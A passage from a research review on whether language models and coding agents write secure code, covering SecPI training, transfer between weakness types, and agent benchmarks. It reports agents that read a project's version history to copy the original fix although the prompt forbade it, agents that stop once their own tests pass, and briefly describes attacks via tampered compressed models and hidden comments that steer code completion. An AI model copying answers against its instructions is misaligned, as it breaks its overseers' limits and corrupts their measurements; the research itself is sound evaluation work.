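| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ 32B | 48.2 → 62.2% | 57.5 → 87.5% | 18.4 → 22.0% | 63.6 → 84.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 46.9 → 54.1% | 63.4 → 85.2% | 15.7 → 17.3% | 64.8 → 81.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 29.6 → 37.1% | 53.7 → 75.4% | 7.3 → 9.3% | 56.9 → 78.9% |
| Llama 70B | 40.8 → 49.2% | 60.9 → 79.8% | 8.1 → 10.1% | 52.5 → 86.0% |

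The original models did so badly on BaxBench that Wang and colleagues first trained them to write complete backends. They had GPT-4o turn suitable problems from their set into 484 backend specifications, combined these with BaxBench's 14 frameworks, and kept the solutions that passed generated functional tests. The "before" scores for BaxBench come from models that already had this training, so the gains come from SecPI rather than practice with the format.

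On average, the secure share on BaxBench rose by 23.3 points and the correct-and-secure rate by only 2.3. Dividing the correct-and-secure rate by the secure share gives an estimate of how many programs worked at all. For every 100 programs, averaged over the four models, the results were roughly these:

| Outcome on BaxBench | Before SecPI | After SecPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and secure | 12 | 15 |
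| Correct but exploited | 8 | 3 |
| Not correct | 80 | 82 |

The gain was small mainly because only about 20 programs in 100 worked initially, so even perfect security would have added only eight. But correctness also fell in all four models. If it had stayed the same, the correct-and-secure rate would have risen by about 4.5 points, so the fall in correctness eliminated roughly half of that possible gain.

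The loss appears larger on CWEval by the same calculation. The share of QwQ's programs that worked fell from about 84% to 71%, and the other three models lost between 5 and 11 percentage points. Some programs may have failed because they were stricter than the functional tests allowed, as happened when Farinha gave Opus 4.5 security requirements on BaxBench.

Wang and colleagues describe the effect on correctness as slight, based on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems unrelated to security. After training, QwQ's score fell from 59.4% to 52.6% and Qwen 14B's from 52.0% to 45.0%, while Qwen 32B and Llama improved by about two points each. A seven-point drop is more than slight, though each model had only one attempt per problem. Qwen 32B also lost about 10 points of correctness on CWEval, despite its gain on LiveCodeBench. A similar loss could have gone undetected in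 SafeCoder's evaluation, which used HumanEval.

When Wang and colleagues gave the teacher's prompt to QwQ without SecPI training, its correct-and-secure rate on CWEval rose to 60.7%, almost as high as after training, and its LiveCodeBench score didn't change. On BaxBench, however, the prompt didn't raise QwQ's correct-and-secure rate, while training raised it by 3.6 points. Training also gave every model its highest secure share on both benchmarks, and it works without users having to write such a prompt.

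### Why naming the right weakness makes a worse lesson

Wang and colleagues tried telling the teacher which CWEs apply to each problem. A model trained on the resulting traces did much worse than one trained on traces where the teacher had to find the CWEs itself. The untrained QwQ, however, wrote safer code with the right CWEs in its prompt than with any other prompt.

The traces for one training problem suggest why. The task is to write a function that updates a Python package, which risks OS command injection through the package's name. When the CWE is supplied, the trace starts with the requirement to avoid OS command injection and goes straight to the fix. Without the CWE, the trace starts with the risk that running a command with an unchecked package name could let someone inject code, labels this CWE-78, and then covers other weaknesses, such as failing to verify a website's security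 certificate.

Both traces lead to a program that checks the name and runs the command safely, but one of them starts from a stated requirement. Nobody supplies the CWE at test time, so a student that has learned from this trace has no starting point, and it may even learn to refer to a requirement that isn't in the prompt. The other trace shows how to get from an ordinary request to the weakness, which the student has to do at test time.

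### ProSec and PurpCode

ProSec, a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues, also tries to avoid collecting fixes by hand. It generates security training examples from vulnerability annotations supplied by experts. According to Wang and colleagues, such datasets cover only a limited range of CWEs because someone has to decide in advance which to include. They give no test results for ProSec, so its transfer can't be compared with SecPI's.

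PurpCode, published by Liu and colleagues in 2025, is closer to SecPI because it also teaches a model to reason about security. It trains the model on explicit security rules, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on 78,000 examples. It also trains the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. In tests by Wang and colleagues, PurpCode's code was both correct and secure 30.9% of the time on CWEval, compared with 54.1% for Qwen 32B with SecPI. PurpCode was slightly ahead on BaxBench, with 18.4% against 17.3%.

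The comparison is weak evidence about which training method is better. PurpCode started from a version of Qwen 32B that wasn't a reasoning model, and PurpCode solved only 26.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems, about half as many as the models SecPI started from. Wang and colleagues don't report how PurpCode's starting model did, so there is no way to tell how much its security training added.

### Transfer from Python to other languages

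All of SecPI's training problems are in Python, so the C, C++, JavaScript and Go tasks in CWEval test whether the training carries over. It did for all four models:

| Change on non-Python tasks (points) | QwQ 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 14B | Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct-and-secure rate | +14.0 | +5.3 | +6.1 | +4.5 |
| Secure share of correct programs | +31.0 | +19.2 | +23.7 | +18.5 |

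The gains in the secure share are about the same as on CWEval overall, so the training seems to have worked nearly as well in languages it didn't cover. The results are much more even than StarCoder-1B's, which depended heavily on the scenario. One difference is that the reasoning in a trace is mostly in English. A step such as "the file name could contain `..`" applies to any language, and the model only has to know how to write the check in C.

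The transfer to vulnerability types absent from training also appeared in whole applications. One BaxBench task asks for a Go service that stores each message as one line of a log file. Before training, QwQ's code wrote messages to the file unchanged, so anyone could add fake log entries by putting a line break in a message. After training, the model identified this as log injection (CWE-117), and its code rejected messages with line breaks.

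### Transfer between injection and memory safety

Testing transfer between CWEs is harder because many of them overlap, as SVEN's buffer overflow result showed. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted related CWEs into two large groups. The injection group has 27 CWEs in which a program mishandles untrusted input, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal. The memory-safety group has 15, including buffer overflows, null pointer dereference, integer overflow, excessive memory allocation and infinite loops.

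They trained QwQ only on problems whose CWEs all belonged to one group, then tested it on the CWEval tasks for the other. The paper prints these results, with the change from the untrained model in brackets:

| Measure | Trained on injection, tested on memory safety | Trained on memory safety, tested on injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct-and-secure rate | 73.3% (+8.9) | 89.3% (+24.8) |
| Secure share of correct programs | 51.3% (+26.0) | 68.8% (+39.3) |

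These figures can't be right, because the correct-and-secure rate is the secure share multiplied by the correctness rate and so can't exceed either. The paper's abstract also gives the memory safety gain as 9.9%, while the table gives 8.9 points. The appendices explain how the researchers grouped the CWEs but don't resolve either problem.

The two row labels seem unlikely to be swapped, though that is the simplest guess. If they were, the share of programs that worked would have risen from 39% to 70% on memory safety and from 46% to 77% on injection, whereas the full SecPI training lowered QwQ's correctness on all three benchmarks.

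More likely, only the percentages are in the wrong rows, and the changes in brackets are in the right ones. On memory safety, the correct-and-secure rate would then have risen by 8.9 points to 51.3%, and the secure share by 26.0 points to 73.3%. Correctness would have fallen from about 90% to 70% on memory safety and from 88% to 77% on injection, much as it did on CWEval as a whole. Only a correction from Wang and colleagues could confirm this reconstruction.

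Every change in the table is positive, so the printing error probably doesn't affect the basic finding that training on one group helped with the other. The strength of the effect is less clear. The experiment used one model, and the paper doesn't give the number of training problems or test tasks in each group. It also doesn't report how the fully trained QwQ did on the same tasks, so readers can't tell what fraction of the usual gain remains when a group is held out.

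### Whether the held-out group was really absent

Wang and colleagues say the vulnerability types in training and testing did not overlap, because they removed problems based on the CWEs the filter had assigned to each one. But the teacher wrote its traces separately, with a prompt to consider any CWEs that might apply. A trace for an injection problem could therefore mention buffer overflows, even if only to rule them out, and the student would train on that text.

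The published traces show how easily this can happen. When the fully trained QwQ wrote the welcome message in C, its reasoning covered null pointers and buffer overflows before cross-site scripting. Its trace for a path traversal task, also in C, lists buffer overflow and out-of-bounds read among the things to avoid. Both tasks would count as injection. However, this model was trained on all the problems, and memory errors are an obvious concern in C.

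The training problems are in Python, where memory-safety errors are rare. The package-update trace, the only published training trace written with SecPI's own prompt, mentions four CWEs, none in the memory-safety group. So leakage may be uncommon, but Wang and colleagues report no count. They could check by searching the injection traces for memory-safety terms, removing any that contain them, and retraining.

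Until someone does this, the result shows transfer only to weaknesses that had no practice problems but may have appeared in the model's training text.

### A habit of checking, or knowledge the model already had

SecPI's transfer has two possible explanations. The training may teach a general habit, in which the model lists what could go wrong, checks each possibility and fixes what applies. Or it may draw out security knowledge that the model had already picked up from its original training data but seldom used. The two are compatible, since a habit of listing weaknesses is useless to a model that doesn't know any. But they imply different things about what the 1,327 examples contribute and where the transfer should stop.

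There is strong evidence that QwQ already had the knowledge. When Wang and colleagues replaced R1's traces with ones QwQ had written itself using the same security prompt, QwQ's secure share on CWEval still rose by 17.4 points and its correct-and-secure rate by 8.6. Those traces can't have contained anything QwQ didn't know. The prompt alone also succeeded on CWEval, which supports the same conclusion.

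On the path traversal task in C, the untrained QwQ's trace identifies the danger but doesn't treat preventing it as part of the task. Near the end of the trace, the model notes that a file name such as `../something` would lead outside the permitted folder, then concludes that this is probably "up to the caller" and leaves the program unchanged. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that the untrained model didn't reason about path traversal at all.

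That example also supports the habit reading, because what changed after training was whether the model acted on the danger. QwQ's reasoning on CWEval contained a security-related word in 45.5% of cases before training and in every case afterwards. This measure is crude, since "validation" and "encode" count as security words. By a stricter measure, the share of cases with terms specific to the weakness being tested rose from 14.5% to 51.8%.

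The best evidence that hardening teaches a habit comes from training on problems unrelated to security. Wang and colleagues took the same number of KodCode problems in which the filter had found no CWE, and had the teacher solve them with the same security prompt. The table shows how this training changed QwQ's results on CWEval, along with a third version that used contest problems.

| Training problems | Correct-and-secure rate (points) | Secure share of correct programs (points) |
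| --- | --- | --- |
| KodCode, relevant to security | +14.0 | +30.0 |
| KodCode, not relevant to security | +7.6 | +25.9 |
| Contest problems | −2.3 | +7.5 |

Traces for harmless problems contain few vulnerabilities to fix, but they do contain the routine of looking for weaknesses, and they produced most of the gain in the share of secure code. Wang and colleagues think the contest problems helped little because they are self-contained puzzles that use no outside libraries, so there is nothing realistic to check.

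Some results do not fit the idea that the student already knew enough. QwQ's secure share rose 30.0 points with R1's traces, compared with 17.4 points with its own. R1's traces may have supplied facts that QwQ lacked, or they may just have been more thorough. Using security-relevant problems also nearly doubled the gain in the correct-and-secure rate, so practice in writing fixes that work probably matters too.

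SecPI seems mostly to teach a model when to use what it already knows. This could also explain why SVEN and SafeCoder transferred less, since they train on particular pieces of code rather than on a way of finding weaknesses. But their models were also much smaller and older, and were evaluated with CodeQL. A fairer test would train QwQ on R1's programs without the reasoning behind them, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

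A habit of checking also doesn't guarantee that the checks are right. In its path traversal program, the trained QwQ checks that the file's full path begins with the path of the permitted folder. Its trace contains the wrong conclusion that this check would reject `/home/user/dataset/file.txt` when the folder is `/home/user/data`. The check would accept the file, because its path begins with `/home/user/data`. The program blocks the obvious attacks by rejecting file names that contain slashes, but a link inside the folder could still lead to a file in `dataset`.

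If hardening mainly draws on the model's existing knowledge, it should fail to transfer to weaknesses absent from the model's earlier training data, such as a dangerous setting in a library released after that data ends. The held-out groups can't test this, because buffer overflows and SQL injection are among the best-documented programming mistakes.

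## What the results say about coding agents

In the ETH benchmarks, a model writes a function or an application in one answer. Many programmers now use a coding agent instead, which is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files, runs the program, and decides what to do next based on the output. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are commercial examples.

An agent can run its code and fix mistakes, such as a missing package, that would ruin an answer written in one attempt. It also usually works in an existing repository, so it has to fit its changes to other people's code, which may be insecure. And it can write more code than its user will read. In "vibe coding", people describe a feature, try it out and accept the code with little or no review.

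BaxBench covers only the last of these, and only partly. It shows how often a working application can still be exploited, which is the risk for someone who accepts working code without reading it. But the model writes each application from scratch and can't run it. Vero and colleagues point out that benchmarks for agents also test skills such as using tools and finding the relevant files, which often have little to do with writing code.

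The ETH group did not test coding agents in its BaxBench and AutoBaxBench papers. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues later adapted some AutoBaxBench scenarios to study how agents propagate vulnerabilities in codebases, and the SecureVibe researchers tested their own agent on BaxBench. Farinha ran Claude Code on the 28 BaxBench scenarios and found that the backends it wrote were about as secure as those an earlier model had written in a single response. Most of the evidence about agents therefore comes from other benchmarks.

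### SusVibes: features that people first got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 feature requests in real Python projects. Its benchmark, SusVibes, comes mainly from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task starts from a commit that fixed a known vulnerability and added tests for it. The researchers restore the version before the fix, delete the vulnerable feature, and have a language model write a request for that feature without mentioning security. The agent then implements the feature from this request.

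The project's existing tests check whether the new version works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether the vulnerability is back. The researchers inspected all the security tests by hand and rewrote those that would have rejected a safe solution only because it differed from the original fix. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution has 175 lines. The tasks cover 79 CWEs, compared with 13 in BaxBench.

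In one task from the web framework Django, the agent has to write `verify_password`, which compares a typed password with a stored hash. If an account has no usable password, the safe version does a dummy calculation so that the response takes as long as usual. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately, which lets an attacker discover valid usernames by timing the responses.

Zhao and colleagues combined four models with three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of tasks with a working solution, and the second is the percentage with a solution that was both working and secure.

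| Framework | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 |

Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent wrote the most working solutions, but 79% of them were vulnerable, even though the prompt included a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues also named the CWE to avoid, the number of correct and secure solutions rose only from 22 to 28 out of 186, and 75 working solutions were still vulnerable.

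In another test, the agent chose the likely CWEs itself before it wrote any code. This gave 27 correct and secure solutions, but the number that worked fell from 106 to 93. The agent picked about seven CWEs per task. Its picks included 67% of the correct CWEs when the solution was secure, and 56% when it worked but was vulnerable. Identifying the risk seems to help a little, but Claude 4 Sonnet often failed to write the defence even when it had identified the weakness.

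### Newer agents on SusVibes

In *Is AI Coding Safe?*, Compagna (2026) reran part of SusVibes for a company that sells software security tools. His results for four of the original combinations were close to the published ones. He then tested newer products. By April 2026, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code for 84.4% of the tasks, but only 7.8% of its solutions were both correct and secure. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of correct and secure solutions, at 17.3%.

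These scores had to be corrected because some agents had looked up the answer. Each project came with its version history, which contained the original fix. In SWE-agent, Opus 4.6 used that history in 163 of 200 tasks, although the prompt prohibited this. Compagna discarded the results he identified as copied. Two months later, Compagna (2026) reported that answers left in the agent's workspace and models recalling the published fix had also inflated scores.

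The company, Endor Labs, has since reported 29.1% for Cursor with Claude Fable 5 and 23.5% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for Codex with GPT-5.4 also rose, from 17.3% to 21.8%, so some of the apparent progress since April comes from changes in scoring or from rerunning the tests. In the newer figures, Codex produced working solutions 70.9% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 63.1% with GPT-5.4, but only about a third of the working solutions were secure with either model.

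### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

SusVibes covers only Python. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers seven languages, with 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability yields three tasks, in which the agent has to fill in missing functions, write whole missing files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The specification describes what the software should do and gives no security advice.

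Agents can build and run the project, but they have no internet access and can't see the tests. As in BaxBench, the security tests attack the running program. The researchers also pasted the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and checked that their tests would still reject it, since a test that only searched the source text might accept it.

| Model | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct programs |
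| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the other models ran in Claude Code. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications, but it ranked in the middle.

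Wu and colleagues report that as agents had to rebuild more code, the correct-and-secure rate stayed flat or rose for every model. Their figures contradict this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose rate fell from 22.7% on the smallest tasks to 16.0% on the largest. The cleanest comparison uses the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models wrote working code at every task size. On these, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 23.1% to 42.3%, and the other models moved by less than eight points in either direction.

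Wu and colleagues suggest that filling a gap in existing code can lead the agent to recreate the vulnerable original, while an agent that builds a whole module can choose its own design. This would fit the old Copilot experiment, in which an unsafe function in the file led to more unsafe code. It would also mean that BaxBench, where the model starts from scratch, is easier in this respect than work on an insecure repository. But so far the effect is clear in only one model.

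### Whether newer models narrow the gap

The longitudinal study by Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models without an agent framework. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 single-function tasks. The researchers measured the gap as the share of all programs that worked but were insecure.

For OpenAI's flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5 had already reached about 10%. Google's models improved as much in absolute terms, but their share of working but insecure programs hardly changed. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were also secure rose by about the same amount, so 28% still worked but were insecure.

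Some weaknesses got worse in newer models. In tasks that test for resource exhaustion, older models searched for the user's text literally, but the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated it as a regular expression, which lets an attacker tie up the program. Log injection remained close to its maximum in every model family, even though removing line breaks from the input fixes it.

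GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both this study and the Last Secure Code Benchmark, wrote working but insecure code in 13% of attempts at single functions and 64% of the agent tasks. The difference doesn't measure the effect of working as an agent, because the agent tasks come from real vulnerabilities the researchers selected partly for difficulty. Most of the models are also newer than CWEval and may have seen its tasks in training. Still, a small gap between working and secure code on short, familiar problems is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do in a large project.

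### Why feedback helps with correctness more than security

A likely reason for the gap is that agents get feedback on whether their code works but not on whether it is safe. An agent can try again after a failed test or a crash, but it gets no such signal from a vulnerability that ordinary input never triggers. Compagna makes the same argument about training, where test suites provide many examples of code that works or fails but few of code that is secure or insecure.

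In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, Kimi K3 had to write a Java service that imports settings from an archive of YAML files. It read the uploaded text with `new Yaml().load(text)`, which can create any Java object named in the file, so a malicious file can run code on the server. Kimi then wrote 27 checks, found that the service wrongly reported success for a corrupt archive, fixed this and expanded the set to 33 checks. None of them used a malicious file. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four attacks succeeded. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed the security tests by using the library's `SafeConstructor`, which does not create arbitrary Java objects.

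The number of steps also fits this explanation. If agents made code secure by testing and repairing it, secure solutions should take more steps than vulnerable ones. For most models, both took about the same number. Only Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 took markedly more steps on secure solutions, in the largest tasks. Whether code is secure therefore seems to be decided mostly while the agent is writing it. A stronger test would compare agents that receive feedback from attacks with agents that receive only functional feedback.

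The agent loop of testing and revising code doesn't reliably help even with correctness. In *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark in which models and agents write programs from a specification, Codex had a correct-and-secure rate of 15.6% and OpenHands 6.4%, both using GPT-5.4. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 2.9%, less than half the rate of an Opus model that answered directly. Agents that did revise their code often submitted it once it passed tests they had written themselves, which could miss what the task required.

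Missing feedback is probably only part of the explanation. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts per model in the Last Secure Code Benchmark and found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Memory can also raise a score, as it did in the SusVibes runs where models recalled the fix.

### Adding security checks to the loop

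SCGAgent, a system from Berkeley, combines security advice with functional tests when writing code. Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of concrete rules for it, such as converting text to numbers in C with `strtol` instead of `atoi`, which handles errors badly. The model drafts a program and some unit tests, then predicts which CWEs might apply. The system looks up the rules for those CWEs, and the model applies the relevant ones one at a time. After each change, the system runs the unit tests. If one fails, the model decides whether to repair the program or replace the tests.

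The last step turned out to be essential. The table shows results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on CWEval's 31 C tasks.

| Version | Correct | Correct and secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No security advice | 87.1% | 60.6% |
| Rules only | 80.6% | 69.9% |
| Rules, and repairs until the tests pass | 72.0% | 63.4% |
| Rules, and repairs to the program or the tests | 85.2% | 75.5% |

The rules made programs more secure but broke some of them. Making the model satisfy its own tests broke even more programs, because many of the tests were wrong. Correctness recovered only when the model could also reject the tests. In one example, a new check on user names was too strict to pass a test, so the model loosened it but kept the part that stopped the attack.

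With GPT-4o and o4-mini, Saul and colleagues got lower correct-and-secure rates from SCGAgent than from a one-sentence security reminder, probably because those models wrote worse tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the right CWE less than half the time, and supplying the correct CWEs and reliable tests raised its correct-and-secure rate to 84.9%. These models are all from 2024 and 2025, and 31 short tasks are a small sample.

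Saul and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier CWEval test in which SafeCoder roughly halved both how often a model's code was correct and how often it was both correct and secure. SCGAgent also works with commercial models whose weights are secret, and its users can add a rule for a new weakness without retraining.

*MACGen* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model with different prompts as a planner, a security adviser, a coder and a reviewer. The reviewer checks function and security separately and can send the code back at most twice. Compared with a plain prompt, this raised the correct-and-secure rate on BaxBench by 10 points for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-4o mini.

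Not all of these gains come from the review. On CWEval, a simpler method that only looks up security guidelines raised GPT-4o's score from 50.4% to 67.2%, while MACGen raised it to 70.6%. Across the six models Yu and colleagues tested on CWEval, MACGen scored 3 to 15 points higher than the simpler method. The reviewer also only reads the code, so its judgments are not confirmed by tests.

Using a model from a different company as the reviewer might catch more flaws. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, at least one of the six models wrote a correct and secure solution for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model. The 44% is an optimistic estimate of what several models could achieve together, because someone would have to be able to tell which solution is safe.

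A common suggestion is to have coding agents check their code with an analyser, but it can only give feedback on flaws it detects. CodeQL missed nearly all the vulnerable programs that Dai and colleagues identified by hand, so an agent that stopped when CodeQL found nothing would often stop while its code was still vulnerable. Fuzzing, which feeds a program unexpected inputs to see if it crashes, rarely raises false alarms but mostly finds memory errors.

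Real exploits would give agents better feedback. Wu and colleagues recommend training agents to write security tests and fix the vulnerabilities they find, though they haven't tried it. AutoBaxBuilder can already write exploits cheaply, but von Arx and colleagues used them to grade finished programs. An agent that repaired its code against a fixed set of exploits might learn to block only those, so a fair evaluation would need exploits it hadn't seen.

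Some protection can come from the libraries an agent uses. In the longitudinal study, 80% of working Python programs for unsafe deserialisation tasks were vulnerable, mostly because they used an unsafe YAML loader that the prompt had imported. None of the working JavaScript programs were vulnerable, because their YAML library is safe by default. If a project offers only the safe function, neither people nor agents can choose the unsafe one.

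### Objections to the agent benchmarks

Farinha's objection to BaxBench, that it penalizes models for not meeting requirements nobody gave them, can also be made against these benchmarks. One task in the Last Secure Code Benchmark comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on a server. The specification describes a function that fetches a web address or, if the address begins with `file://`, reads a local file. The security tests call the function with the path to `/etc/passwd`, a system file, and require it to refuse any file outside the models folder. All six agents wrote a function that reads any file it is given. The specification doesn't mention the restriction, and the agents had no way to ask a user about it.

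Security policies missing from the specifications don't seem to explain most of the failures. Wu and colleagues identify four groups of weaknesses where the defence is a policy that the specification leaves out: access control, input validation, information exposure and server-side request forgery (making a server fetch something it shouldn't, as in the LocalAI case). Excluding these groups leaves 95 of the 150 vulnerabilities and raises the average correct-and-secure rate over the six models only from 21% to 26%. The rate is only 34% even for memory errors, where the defence is often a simple bounds check.

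A better objection is that people write vulnerable code too. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a human programmer first wrote insecurely, so the original programmers would all have failed the security tests. Most of the tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark come from published vulnerabilities in real projects, and *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reconstructs situations in which vulnerabilities entered the code. The results from SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark show that agents repeat many known human mistakes. They can't show whether agents write less secure code than people, because they include no new human attempts at the same tasks.

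This way of choosing tasks also means that the failure rates don't represent ordinary work. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and an administrator's area, and attacked the results with 33 exploit tests. According to figures from Amplifying, which published the study, both agents passed over 92% of the tests with the Python framework FastAPI. With the JavaScript framework Next.js, Claude Code passed 73% and Codex 75%.

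These percentages count individual tests, so an application that passes 92% of them still has at least one vulnerability. The study is small, with three attempts per agent and framework, but it suggests that agents handle common features in a well-supported framework much better than the hard cases in SusVibes.

### Finding flaws and writing safe code

The strongest argument for optimism is that current models are good at finding vulnerabilities. Ong and Vikati cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in decades-old code. A model that can do this must encode a lot of information about what makes code unsafe.

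Models show little of that skill in the code they write by default. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026, wrote correct and secure code for about a quarter of the tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. Their developers have since released newer models, but these benchmarks have no published results for them yet.

Asking agents for secure code makes a large difference. Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one added sentence telling them to meet the functional requirements while keeping the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

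| Model | Correct, no reminder | Correct, with reminder | Correct and secure, no reminder | Correct and secure, with reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's correct-and-secure rate almost doubled with hardly any loss of correctness. Wu and colleagues conclude from the remaining failures that models still lack knowledge of secure coding. The gains show that part of the problem, for three of the four models, is that they don't use the knowledge they have unless asked. The reminder also worked far better than naming the exact weakness did for Claude 4 Sonnet in SusVibes. This suggests that newer models have more knowledge of secure coding, though the tasks differ.

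Even with the reminder, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were vulnerable. Finding a flaw in a finished program may be easier than writing a program without any, because the search has a clear goal and succeeds once it finds a single flaw. Researchers could test this by asking each agent to find the flaws in the vulnerable programs it wrote for these benchmarks. If it found most of them, a second pass over the code would be a simple remedy.

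### Which ETH findings apply to agents

BaxBench shows that models often write working but exploitable backends when they answer once. SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark found the same pattern in agents, using different tasks and tests. A security reminder also helped in both settings, so both findings have been measured in agents and not just inferred from single answers.

It is still an inference that hardening would help coding agents, because He and Vechev tested SVEN on short completions, and SafeCoder's and SecPI's results also come from single answers. SecPI seems the most likely to help an agent, because it teaches a model to look for weaknesses when the user hasn't mentioned them, which Kimi K3 failed to do in the YAML task. But the model learned this from short Python problems. In a session with hundreds of steps, it might consider security at the start but not when it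 writes the dangerous line, or it might add checks that break the rest of the project.

The attacks may carry over to agents too. An agent that runs on a tampered, compressed model would start with the same tendency to write insecure code, and functional tests wouldn't reveal it. The effect of INSEC's hidden comment is harder to predict. An agent reads far more text than a completion tool, so an attacker has more places to hide an instruction, but a few odd characters may also have less influence on a long task. Jenko and colleagues tested only code completion, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.
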